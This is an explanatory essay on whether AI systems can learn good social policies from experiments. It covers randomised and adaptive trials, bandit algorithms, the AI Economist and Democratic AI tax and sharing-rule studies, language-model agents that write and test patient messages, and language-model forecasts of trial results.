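# Can an AI learn which social arrangements are good by running policy experiments?

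## What is a policy experiment, and what might an AI learn from one?

A policy experiment is a trial of a law, benefit or public service on the people who would live under it. Researchers give different versions of the policy to different groups and later compare how the groups fare. Governments and academics have run large policy experiments since the late 1960s, testing policies such as guaranteed incomes, after-school centres and free reading glasses.

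An AI that advised a government could use the same method to choose among social arrangements, meaning the rules, programmes and institutions that shape how people live together. It would assign arrangements to people, measure what followed, keep whichever did best, and test it against a new one. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) proposed much the same routine for human administrators. He wanted the United States and other modern nations to try out programmes meant to solve particular social problems, find out whether they worked, and keep, copy, change or drop them accordingly.

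Policy experiments are appealing partly because confident opinions about social programmes are often wrong. *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper, gives the example of Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenage offenders into prison for a day to frighten them away from crime. The programme had public money, celebrity backing and a film, but a review of seven randomised trials found that teenagers who took part were more likely to offend later than those who did not.

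### Random assignment and the treatment effect

Comparing people who took a job-training course with people who did not can mislead, because the groups may have differed before the course began. This is called selection bias. Campbell jokingly advised "trapped administrators", who could not risk an honest evaluation, to exploit it by counting only those who finished the course as trained and using the dropouts and no-shows as the comparison. The finishers will tend to have more determination and steadier families, so they will do better afterwards even if the course taught them nothing.

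Comparing the same place before and after a reform can also mislead. In 1955 Connecticut had a record number of traffic deaths, and its governor responded with a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. But deaths usually fall the year after a record whatever anyone does, because a record is partly bad luck. Campbell concluded that the crackdown probably did some good and that at least part of the fall was an artefact of when the governor chose to act. An AI that changed a policy whenever the figures looked worst would see an improvement after most of its changes, even if the changes had no effect.

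A little notation makes the problem exact. For each person there are two possible outcomes: Y(A), what happens if she gets policy A, and Y(B), what happens if she gets policy B. The treatment effect for her is Y(A) − Y(B). Nobody can observe it, since she gets only one of the two. What researchers can observe is the gap between the people who got A and the people who got B, and that gap has two parts:

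observed gap = average of Y(A) − Y(B) among those who got A, plus (average Y(B) among those who got A − average Y(B) among those who got B)

The first part is the effect of getting A rather than B on the people who got A. The part in brackets is the selection bias, the gap that would have appeared even if everyone had got B.

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns policies at random, regardless of people's motivation, health or family. Apart from chance differences, both groups would therefore have done equally well under B, so the bracketed part is zero on average. This holds even for traits that nobody measured or thought of, which is the main advantage of randomising over statistical adjustment. The chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and the standard error gives their likely size.

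Random assignment protects against selection bias only while the groups stay as they were assigned. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (Campbell 1991, written in 1971) describes a trial that offered a project lawyer to a random sample of arrested juveniles, of whom 60% accepted. Comparing only those who accepted with the juveniles who got no offer would bring back selection bias. The unbiased comparison includes everyone who got the offer, whether or not they used it, though this dilutes the effect. Uneven follow-up causes a similar bias. In one education trial, the researchers lost 21% of the treated group and 37% of the controls.

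### Two programmes for jobseekers

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 2,000 jobseekers to two programmes, 1,000 to each. Programme A imposes strict job-search duties, and programme B gives support without conditions. After a year, the researchers trace all the jobseekers and record two outcome measures, the quantities they will use to judge the programmes.

| | Programme A (strict duties) | Programme B (unconditional support) |
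|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Employed after a year | 560 (56%) | 500 (50%) |
| Mean life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

The employment gap is 6 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.4. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100. This one excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap, though the true effect could be under 2 points or over 10. The satisfaction gap of 0.4 is in the opposite direction. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of that gap is about 0.09, so chance is a poor explanation there too.

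So the trial gives good grounds for thinking that, among these jobseekers and in that year, A put more people in work than B did and left them less satisfied with their lives. Both figures only compare A with B. No third group went without a programme, so B's 50% might be better or worse than the result of doing nothing. The figures are also averages, so a gap of 6 points could mean that A found work for 60 more people in every 1,000 and harmed nobody's chances. Taken at face value, the same totals are equally consistent with A getting 500 people into jobs they would not have had under B and keeping 440 out of jobs they would have had. The figures also don't show which part of A caused the differences, or whether the result would hold in another town.

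The satisfaction scores need extra caution because, as Campbell pointed out, people tend to praise a benefit they have received out of courtesy, especially when the agency that provides it is asking and knows their names. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, since recipients know what they got. Some of B's 0.4 could reflect courtesy, so it would be sensible to have an independent team run the survey.

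### From the income trials to the present

Real trials have followed the pattern in the jobseeker example. In the late 1960s and 1970s the US federal government sponsored four large trials of a negative income tax, which guarantees every household a minimum income and withdraws the payment gradually as earnings rise. Munnell (1986) explains in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that the aim was to measure how people responded to different benefit levels and tax rates. The first trial began in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1968, with two-parent and mostly urban families, and was the first social experiment on anything like that scale. Others followed in Gary, Indiana, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, and in Seattle and Denver. The trials were mainly meant to measure how much less people would work, and they found that people worked somewhat less. The Seattle-Denver trial also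 seemed to show that the payments broke up marriages, which reduced political support for a negative income tax.

Decades later the economist W. Craig Riddell co-wrote a re-analysis showing that the Gary and Seattle trials fail balancing tests, which check whether the groups were as similar at the outset as random assignment should make them. The marital finding came from Seattle alone, and the re-analysis rejects it. In New Jersey, Denver and a Canadian trial in Manitoba, the fall in work was much larger than economists had believed. Yet newly collected archival records from Manitoba also show substantial rises in happiness, marital satisfaction and social activity. On those estimates, the guaranteed income in Manitoba had roughly the same effects as programme B in the example. Researchers were still revising the basic results of these prominent trials so long afterwards, which is sobering.

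In the 1990s, development economists began using the method to study schooling, health and poverty in low-income countries. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for this work. Much of it compares different ways of reaching the same goal. For example, Jacobzone and colleagues cite research on how to keep children in school by J-PAL, a network that Banerjee and Duflo helped to found. Free uniforms in Kenya and an unconditional cash transfer in Malawi both increased schooling, and the uniforms added more schooling per dollar.

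Governments in rich countries have moved more slowly. Britain set up a network of "What Works" centres in 2013, and Australia set up a central evaluation unit in 2023, but Jacobzone and colleagues judge that randomised trials and similar methods are still underused. They blame cost, missing skills, slow access to data and the assumption that programmes already work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the sort of body that would run a jobseeker trial, spends 0.24% of its budget on research, evaluation and analysis.

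Governments evaluate policy unevenly, whether by trials or other methods. In a 2023 survey that the OECD's *Public policy evaluation* reports, all 31 responding countries evaluated policies in some form, but only 7 had a mechanism for following up the findings of every evaluation. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) found that 31% of the British government's largest projects had a robust plan for measuring impact. The Data Foundation recorded that the US Department of Education dissolved nearly all its research and evaluation units in March 2025. Only five of the 200 government uses of AI that the OECD examined in 2025 concerned evaluation, the fewest for any of the 11 functions it looked at. An AI learning from existing trials would have many to draw on in health and international development, but few in most other areas of social policy.

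### Who weighs the results?

In 1971 Campbell sketched an "experimenting society" that would prefer trying a reform to commissioning another study of the problem. It would open its records so that critics could reanalyse them, and it would let different regions try different things and check one another's discoveries. He contrasted this with the kind of planning, Marxist or corporate, in which planners derive the best arrangement from a theory and never use the results to test the theory. He did not expect the process to reach a perfect state. Since every stage would be transitional, he concluded that each step had to be an improvement in itself.

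Such a society would need a way to combine its findings, because each trial would yield several flawed indicators, some favourable and some not. One option Campbell considered was a board of experts that would combine the data and issue decisions, perhaps with a computerised procedure that drew on detailed knowledge of what the public values. This is close to the AI adviser described in the opening paragraphs. Campbell rejected it, at least for the time being, because he thought it would hide the uncertainty of the science from the public, and because the points on which experts disagreed would often be ones that voters and legislators had a vital interest in settling themselves. He did think the machinery was worth building as an aid, and mentioned with approval a computer system that let decision-makers see and change how heavily they weighted each consideration. His objection concerns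 openness and authority more than accuracy, so making the machine more capable would not by itself resolve it.

What the board or the machine would have to supply is a welfare function, a rule that turns several outcomes for many people into one score by which policies can be ranked. For the jobseekers the simplest would be

score = (a × employment rate) + (b × mean life satisfaction)

where a and b are weights. Neither number appears anywhere in the trial data, and a different pair can reverse the ranking of A and B. Even the use of averages is a choice, since it counts a gain to someone contented the same as an equal gain to someone in misery. A different welfare function might give extra weight to the worst off.

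### Means, weights and ends

So whether an AI can learn which arrangements are good depends on what it is supposed to learn. It might learn *means*, that is, how to reach a goal that someone has already set. People in government usually have this in mind when they talk about "what works". Cowen, Virk and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized Controlled Trials*, define the phrase as an interest in which interventions produce "a given desired outcome", and note sceptics' complaint that the approach avoids examining the values behind the policies. If the goal is employment and the choice is between A and B, the jobseeker trial shows which works better about as well as any evidence could, for those people in that year.

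Or it might learn *weights*, the rates at which to trade one goal against another. The trial shows only the trade-off available, about 6 points of employment against 0.4 points of satisfaction. Judging whether that trade is worth making requires a different kind of evidence. An AI could ask jobseekers which package they would prefer, or watch which programme they pick when they have a free choice. Campbell wanted social scientists to study how people rank and combine values, but he listed as an unsolved problem whether the trade-offs people endorse in an interview match those they would make in their own lives.

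On the most ambitious reading, an AI would learn *ends*, meaning which goals are worth having. Employment may matter only for the income and company it brings. Freedom from an official's supervision may also be worth having, but nobody in the trial recorded it. To catch such omissions, Campbell proposed interviewing citizens about what they valued and recruiting critics, including those hostile to measurement, to name what the indicators left out. He also expected repeated experiments to draw capitalist and communist societies towards a common optimum, because he assumed that some human preferences for the good life are universal. On his account, those preferences determine which arrangement is best, and the experiments only reveal which arrangement satisfies them. An AI could learn ends from experiments only if some result could count against the standard of success itself, and a trial scored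 only on employment and life satisfaction cannot record such a result.

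## How would an AI choose policies by experiment, and what have such systems found?

In the jobseeker trial, 1,000 people got each programme, and the results came a year later. An AI could instead run an adaptive experiment, which uses results as they come in. People join in waves, and the outcomes of each wave change how many people in the next wave get each policy. Medical researchers and online advertisers already run trials this way, and economists have begun to.

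The simplest systems are bandit algorithms, which choose from a short list of policies written by people. They are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler faced with several machines has to find out which pays best while losing money on the others. More complex systems have searched through tax schedules and sharing rules that nobody had listed, and since 2025 language models have written new interventions themselves. All of these systems maximise a number, and they differ most in where that number comes from.

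### Assigning people wave by wave

An adaptive experiment on the two jobseeker programmes would run as follows.

1. The experimenter states a prior, meaning what she believes about each programme before seeing any results. A uniform prior treats every employment rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
2. She assigns a first wave of jobseekers, usually in equal shares.
3. She records the outcomes and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
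4. An algorithm turns the updated beliefs into shares for the next wave, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
5. After the last wave, she adopts the programme with the highest expected outcome for everyone else.

Suppose the first wave has 100 people in each programme, and 56 find work under A and 50 under B. With a uniform prior, the updated belief about each employment rate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. That gives Beta(57, 45) for A, with a mean of 0.559, and Beta(51, 51) for B, with a mean of 0.500. The difference between the two rates has a mean of 0.059 and a standard deviation of about 0.069, so the probability that A is the better programme is about 0.80.

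Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, gives each policy a share of the next wave equal to the probability that it is the best one. If the second wave also has 200 people, about 160 go to A and 40 to B. By conventional standards the first wave is inconclusive, since the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 20 percentage points. Thompson sampling still shifts people toward A, in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

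The calculation used only employment. Suppose the first wave also showed the 0.4-point gap in life satisfaction in B's favour. With 100 people in each programme and a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that B leaves people more satisfied is about 0.92. If the same algorithm used satisfaction as its reward, it would send 92% of the next wave to B.

### Helping participants and learning for later

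If the true employment rates are 56% and 50%, about 110 people in the second wave find work under the 160–40 split, against 106 under an equal split. But the uneven split makes the estimate of the gap less precise, with a standard error after two waves of 5.2 points instead of 5.0. This loss of precision is trivial at first, but it grows. Once the probability that A is better reaches 0.98, only 4 of the next 200 people get B, so the experiment produces very little new evidence about B. If A's lead was luck, it could take many waves to find out.

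Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, separate two ways of losing out. Participants lose when the experiment gives them something worse than the best policy. Everybody else loses when the experimenter picks the wrong policy at the end. A government that tests a benefit on a few thousand people before giving it to millions should care mostly about the final choice, whereas Thompson sampling mainly serves the participants. (Whether participants are owed the better policy is a separate, ethical question.)

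Their alternative, exploration sampling, starts from the same probabilities. If p is the probability that a policy is the best, its share of the next wave is proportional to p(1 − p). With only two policies, this always gives equal shares: for the jobseekers, 0.80 × 0.20 is the same as 0.20 × 0.80. The method makes a difference when there are three or more. Suppose the trial had a third programme, C, and the first wave left these probabilities:

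| | Probability of being best | Next wave under Thompson sampling | Next wave under exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 0.70 | 70% | 47% |
| Programme B | 0.25 | 25% | 42% |
| Programme C | 0.05 | 5% | 11% |

Exploration sampling never assigns more than half of the people in a wave to the leading policy. It shifts people from that policy to its closest competitors, because it is still unclear which of these policies is best.

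The theory behind this is partly sound. Under Thompson sampling, the share of people assigned to inferior policies shrinks towards zero. Any method that treats its participants that well can reduce the chance of a wrong final choice only slowly as the sample grows, whereas a method that keeps testing every policy on a fixed share of people reduces it exponentially. Kasy and Sautmann also claimed to prove that exploration sampling cuts the expected loss from a wrong choice at the best exponential rate possible when half the sample goes to the best policy. In *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021), Ariu, Kato and colleagues gave a counterexample and proved a weaker version, which measures the loss using the experimenter's remaining doubt about which policy is best.

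The practical case rests more on simulations. Kasy and Sautmann treated the results of three published experiments in developing countries as the truth and reran each one 100,000 times with different assignment rules. In the most favourable case, equal shares identified the best policy in 93% of runs and exploration sampling over ten waves did so in 99%. Thompson sampling came close, at 98%, and treated participants better. Their average success rate was 4 percentage points below the best policy's, compared with 7 under exploration sampling and 18 under equal shares. In the experiment where the leading policies were hardest to tell apart, exploration sampling found the best one in only 59% of runs, against 53% for equal shares, because better assignment can't make up for a sample that is too small.

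Kasy and Sautmann also tried the method in the field, with an organisation that gives farming advice by phone in India. It wanted to know which of six ways of calling rice farmers would get the most of them to answer five enrolment questions. Over 17 waves and 10,000 phone numbers, the algorithm settled on calling at 10 am, an hour after a text message. Of the farmers called this way, 19.3% answered the questions, and the algorithm calculated a 75% probability that this method was the best of the six. It assigned nearly 40% of all the farmers to this method and under 4% to the least successful one.

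Uneven shares can also mislead analysts. Suppose A and B are equally good, A's 6-point lead in the first wave was luck, and the job market then improves, so that 60% of the second wave find work under either programme. With 160 people in A and 40 in B, the totals for both waves are 152 out of 260 for A and 74 out of 140 for B, a gap of 5.6 points. An equal split of the second wave would have reduced the gap to 3 points. A keeps most of its lead because a larger share of its people looked for work in the good period.

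Statisticians can correct for this by weighting people according to their probability of getting each policy. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this correction does not cover data from a system whose assignment probabilities are unknown. An AI running such a trial would need to record the probabilities it used for every person.

### Jobseekers in Jordan

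*An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial much like the jobseeker example. The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, ran it in Jordan in 2019 with 3,770 people who wanted paid work, about half of them Syrian refugees and half Jordanians. An algorithm assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got a cash grant of 65 dinars, or about $92, according to J-PAL's *Job Search Assistance for Syrian Refugees in Jordan*. Another got information on how to show employers their skills, and a third got a psychological nudge to keep searching. The control group got only a leaflet.

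The algorithm was a compromise between an ordinary trial and Thompson sampling. It split a fifth of its assignments equally among the options, so each option always got at least 5% of new arrivals. The rest depended on each option's probability of being best. The algorithm calculated those probabilities separately for 16 groups, defined by nationality, sex, schooling and work history, but used evidence from each group to inform its estimates for the others. For the first eight weeks everyone had the same odds. The algorithm then began to learn from a single reward, which was whether people said, in a phone call six weeks after getting help, that they had paid work.

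At six weeks, none of the three kinds of help had made a noticeable difference on average. The algorithm had very little to learn from, so the overall share of people assigned to each option stayed close to 25%. It did find differences for a few groups, and by the end it was assigning 60% of newly enrolled Syrian women with less schooling and no work experience to the cash grant. Caria and colleagues estimate that giving each group its best option would raise six-week employment by about 1 percentage point, a relative increase of 20%, though the uncertainty is wide.

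The larger effects came later. In the study's published version (2024), Caria and colleagues report that the cash grant raised employment among Syrians by 5.2 percentage points after two months and 3.6 after four. The algorithm did not use those results. When the researchers simulated the same trial with two-month employment as the reward, the algorithm quickly moved people to the best options and could have doubled the employment gains of a standard trial. The six-week figures may also have been wrong. On VoxDev, a development economics site, the researchers speculate that refugees were unwilling to tell unfamiliar interviewers about informal jobs.

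Adaptive trials will often have this problem. An algorithm can learn between waves only from the outcomes available by then, which favours effects that appear quickly. If each wave of the jobseeker trial needed a year to produce employment figures, five waves would take five years.

The Jordan system learned about means, in the previous section's terms. The researchers and the International Rescue Committee had already chosen paid work as the goal and decided to measure it after six weeks, and no data the algorithm received could have changed either decision.

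### Tax rates from a simulated economy

A tax schedule has too many versions for a bandit algorithm to try on real people. Seven income brackets, with rates in steps of 10 points, allow more than 19 million schedules. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used simulated workers instead. This was an early attempt to have an AI design an economic policy from scratch, and they published a fuller version in 2022.

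The simulated workers live on a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some earn more per house than others. Each worker is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with after-tax income and falls with effort. Another network, the planner, sets the tax rate for each bracket at the start of every simulated year, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner is also trained by reinforcement learning. In the main version, its reward is productivity (total income) multiplied by equality, which rises as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, falls.

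Training the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because the workers are adapting to taxes that keep changing. Early on, a worker that doesn't yet know how to earn can face such heavy taxes that it learns to do nothing. To address this, Zheng and colleagues phased in labour costs, then taxes. They also kept the tax rates highly random at first, so that the workers experienced many different schedules before the planner began to optimise.

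The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rates under simplifying assumptions. In a simple economy that met those assumptions, the planner found nearly the same rates as the formula. Zheng and colleagues report in the 2022 version that, in the full simulation with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 12% on productivity times equality. With ten workers the gain was 8.6%. The formula assumes that workers don't affect one another, but in the simulation they did. When the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorer workers who sold them earned less.

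The planner's tax schedules were odd. Marginal rates rise steadily with income in most tax systems, and they mostly fell under the Saez formula. The planner set its highest rates on lower-middle incomes and its lowest rates just below and just above them. In their review of this research, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that rates in the original study exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Zheng and colleagues could not offer an intuitive explanation for the schedules and did not mean them for real use.

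One of the AI's schedules was tested on people alongside three other tax systems. Groups of four American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played a version of the game for money under each system, in random order. On productivity times equality, the AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez formula, and its only statistically significant advantage was over no tax. On a measure that gives more weight to people with less money, it beat all three alternatives.

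This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues removed trading from the game because they could not design a usable interface for it, though trading was central to the simulated economy. They also dropped 14 of 125 games because total output was too low. Some players had lost their connection or stopped moving. Output is half of what the study was measuring, so excluding these games could have favoured one tax system over another. People also did things the simulated workers had not learned, such as blocking others from the wood and stone. The 2022 version left out the human results, which Tacchetti and colleagues call "somewhat equivocal".

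The AI Economist learned how to pursue a goal that Zheng and colleagues had set, which was to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. Under that goal, a 10% fall in total income is worth accepting for any rise in equality above about 11%, and the planner could not change this trade-off. Zheng and colleagues also trained it with a different reward, the average of the workers' utilities with extra weight for those on low incomes. With ten workers, the two rewards produced different tax schedules. They also ranked the existing systems differently. The Saez formula always beat the American federal schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on productivity times equality.

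### A sharing rule learned from votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to get the trade-off from people instead of writing it into a formula. They used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the version of the game. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% and is then shared out according to a rule.

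If the rule splits the pool equally, each coin put in comes back as 0.4 coins to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6. Players notice this, and contributions dwindle. A "libertarian" rule pays players in proportion to what they put in, which encourages contributions but keeps the rich player rich. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so someone who gives 4 out of 4 gets more than someone who gives 4 out of 10. Poorer players like this rule and soon contribute more, but the rich player does neither.

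To find a sharing rule that people would like better, Koster and colleagues first recorded many human games. They trained neural networks to imitate how the players contributed and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Next they tried the rule on new people, who played one game under the AI's rule and another under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to use in a final paid game. The researchers used the new data to update the simulated players and repeated the process.

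| Rival rule | How it shared the pool | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66% |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of own coins contributed | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | Mostly to the poorer players, if players started unequal | 57% |
| Human referees trained to win votes | At the referee's discretion | 63% |

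The AI's rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian one, but it gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It therefore favoured the poor and punished free riders. In the most unequal games, it got 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to 50% to count as a win or a loss.

The rival in the fourth row of the table tests whether the method needs human data. Koster and colleagues produced it by running the same training with simulated players that only maximised their own winnings, which would be enough if people behaved that way. When players started unequal, the resulting rule mostly ignored the rich player and paid the three poorer ones, who could outvote her. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. When all players started equal, this rule and the one trained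 on human data did about equally well, so human data mattered most under inequality.

Democratic AI came closer than the AI Economist to learning how to weigh equality against output. The researchers did not tell it how much output to give up for equality, and it found a mixture that players preferred to the standard ones after trying both for a few minutes. But the votes give only indirect evidence of how people weigh the two. A player may vote for a rule because she thinks it is fair or because it paid her well, and the system did not need to distinguish these motives. The researchers also chose the system's goal of winning a majority, which settled in advance whose preferences would count when players disagreed.

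Democratic AI still depended on its designers to choose which rival rules to train and test against. Its successor, HCMD-zero, described by Tacchetti and colleagues, removed most of that dependence. It starts with a random sharing rule. People play two games under the rule, which differ because the rule includes some randomness, and vote for the one they preferred. The researchers then train models to imitate those players, train a new rule to win more of their votes, and give it to a fresh group. After about seven such cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Like Democratic AI, HCMD-zero learned which trade-offs win votes in this game but could not test whether winning votes was the right aim.

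### Models of people trained under the old rules

Both projects predate ChatGPT, and language models have since given AI systems far broader knowledge of human behaviour. But the obstacles the projects ran into mostly concern experiments and people. In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues, who include researchers from both teams, treat these obstacles as still unsolved.

To design a good rule without testing thousands of versions on people, the AI needs a model of how people will behave under it. The central problem is that the data for this model come from people who lived under some other rule. A model trained on jobseekers who had unconditional support would have no data on how anyone behaves when an official can stop their payments. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy because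 people adjust to it.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the AI Economist's design avoids the critique because its simulated workers relearn how to respond to each new tax. This is true inside the simulation, but the workers adjust as reward-maximising networks do, and the blocking on Mechanical Turk suggests that people adjust differently. HCMD-zero addresses the critique more convincingly because it collects new human data every time the rule changes. Seven rounds are practical when each is a short online game, but seven rounds of a benefit reform would take years, and each would subject real people to a rule that would probably be replaced.

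Even with fresh data, a model that imitates past behaviour will miss sudden shifts in what a whole group does. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which hardly anyone needs until enough other people have one. A model that infers what people want, and assumes they will pursue it, has trouble with situations that people seldom face, because there is little data on their preferences there. Both can be quite poor at predicting behaviour outside the conditions that produced their data, which is where they would be most useful to an AI looking for better arrangements.

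People may also try to outwit the system. In the AI Economist, simulated workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes from year to year. The planner's tax schedule still beat the alternatives, but a learned rule may not hold up against people who set out to exploit it. People could also manipulate the training. If jobseekers knew that an AI would keep or drop strict duties based on employment, they would have a reason to delay taking a job until the duties were dropped.

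Tacchetti and colleagues conclude that the field remains largely at the proof-of-concept stage. *General Social Agents* (2025), a later paper, addresses the old-rules problem directly by describing how to build AI agents that predict how people will play new games for which no human data exist. The method uses social science theories to write the agents' instructions, and keeps only instructions that also predict behaviour in distinct settings. It forecasts the results of experiments instead of running them.

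### Agents that learn from one trial and write the next

The largest recent trials use real people instead of simulated ones. In *PAME-AI*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2025) worked with an American company that texts patients when a doctor has sent them a new prescription. An earlier randomised trial compared 13 versions of the text over 444,691 patient visits. Behavioural experts wrote those versions with help from a chatbot, using familiar ideas from psychology, such as telling patients that most people found the information useful.

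Luo and colleagues gave the results to AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. Some agents checked the data and calculated which messages worked for which patients. Others tested general hypotheses, for example that urgency works better than pointing to what other patients do. A last group used the surviving hypotheses to write 20 new messages. Fifteen relied on well-supported findings, and five tried ideas with weaker evidence. This is the bandit's problem again, except that the system also invented the options. People reviewed the agents' hypotheses, and the company rejected three of the messages, including one that invited patients to look at the prescription "when you're ready".

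A new randomised trial of 74,908 patients tested the remaining 17 messages alongside three from the earlier round. The standard message got 61.3% of patients to click its link, and the best new one, "Dr. Kristen Johnson: New Rx info needs quick review", got 68.8%. If each message went to about the same number of patients, the standard error of that 7.5-point gap is around 1.1 points, so the gap is far too large to be luck, even after allowing for picking the best of 17. But the agents' judgement was much less reliable than this result suggests. The agents supplied good candidates, but the trial was still needed to identify them, since Luo and colleagues single out only three messages as significantly better than the standard one, and the weakest of the 20 got clicks from only about 53% of patients.

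Luo, Agarwal and Gao (2026), in *Beyond One-shot*, report a larger second stage of 248,448 visits. The best AI-written message got 69.8% of patients to click, 6.5 percentage points more than the baseline. They also asked leading language models to pick the winners without seeing data from the first trial, and the models failed. So the agents' advantage seems to have come more from the earlier experiment than from general knowledge about people. That is encouraging for learning from policy trials, at least where one trial closely resembles the next. The comparison with the human experts is harder to interpret, because the experts wrote their messages first, without such data.

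Other systems have shortened the cycle. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes one at a financial service, where agents use Thompson sampling to decide when to contact each customer, through which channel and in what words. The agents update their estimates continuously, while a control group still gets messages scheduled by staff. The paper also notes a drawback of manual scheduling, which is that staff adjust the schedules from experience and leave no formal record of why. An AI that ran policy experiments could at least keep such a record.

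These systems are much better at inventing options than the bandit algorithms were, but they still learn only how to reach a given goal. For the prescription messages, that goal was a click, which is a proxy for what matters, whether patients take the medicine they need. The records from the first trial also showed who had opted out of further messages and who had redeemed the prescription, but Luo and colleagues ranked the new messages by clicks. They acknowledge that longer studies would be needed to show whether any of the new messages changed what patients did afterwards.

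## Can an AI forecast trial results instead of running the trials?

Trials are slow, and they subject people to policies that may turn out to be worse than the alternatives. If an AI could forecast trial results, a government could compare thousands of policies without trying them on anyone.

A researcher can get such a forecast from a language model in two main ways. The direct way is to describe the planned trial and ask for the treatment effect, such as how many percentage points programme A will add to the employment rate. The other way is to simulate the participants. The researcher describes a jobseeker and her programme to the model and asks whether she finds work. After doing this for hundreds of jobseekers in each programme, the researcher compares how many found work in each.

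A language model can give different answers when it simulates a trial and when it predicts the result directly. In *Automated social science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2026) had a model design and run simulated bail hearings, job interviews and auctions. When they asked the model directly what the simulations would show, it usually got the direction of an effect right but not the size. The simulated auction prices closely matched auction theory, but the model's direct predictions of those prices were inaccurate. This suggests that simulation can draw out knowledge that a direct question misses, though the study compared the prices with theory, not with the behavior of real bidders.

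### Asking for the effect

Direct forecasting has since been tested much more rigorously, against real trials. Economists often register a trial in advance by publishing a plan that describes the policy, the participants and the outcomes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found 39 papers that had detailed plans and whose results first became public in 2026. All but two used random assignment. The papers covered topics including support for jobseekers, AI tutoring and locked pouches for pupils' phones.

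Two language models turned the plans into 14,103 forecasting questions without seeing the papers. Of these, 5,307 matched a single number in the published results, and 3,171 of those could be put on a common scale, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much an outcome varies among people. Vivalt then dropped questions that the reported result did not quite answer, and some that were not about treatment effects or were of an unusual type. The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

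If a paper's results were in a model's training data, the model could repeat them instead of forecasting them. Vivalt therefore tested each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, and gave it no access to the web. She also searched talks, abstracts and news coverage for early mentions of the findings, and excluded the whole paper if she found any. The models were also told to report any results they recognised. They reported none for the 39 papers but some for papers already excluded, so this check could detect at least some leakage. Leakage is still possible, but it would have to be widespread to explain Vivalt's results, because every model still beat the simple benchmark described below after she removed the half of the papers it had forecast best.

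The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for the benchmark, which forecasts every effect in a paper as the average effect in the other papers. When about half of people have a job, one SD of employment is 50 percentage points, so 0.053 SD is about 2.7 points. The gap between the two jobseeker programmes was 6 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

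The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a government could use the width of the range to tell roughly which forecasts to trust.

The median doesn't show some large misses, and a few papers account for much of the total error. Mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for forecasting no effect every time. Part of Astra's error comes from chance variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, the remaining error was 0.0145. Its square root is 0.12 SD, or about 6 percentage points of employment, which is as large as the gap between A and B.

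This error is roughly what we would expect from a trial with 140 people in each group, because the standard error of a comparison with n people per group is √(2/n) SD. It is remarkable that a forecast costing a few cents can be as accurate as a small trial, but a government would not normally choose a national benefit system based on a trial of 280 people.

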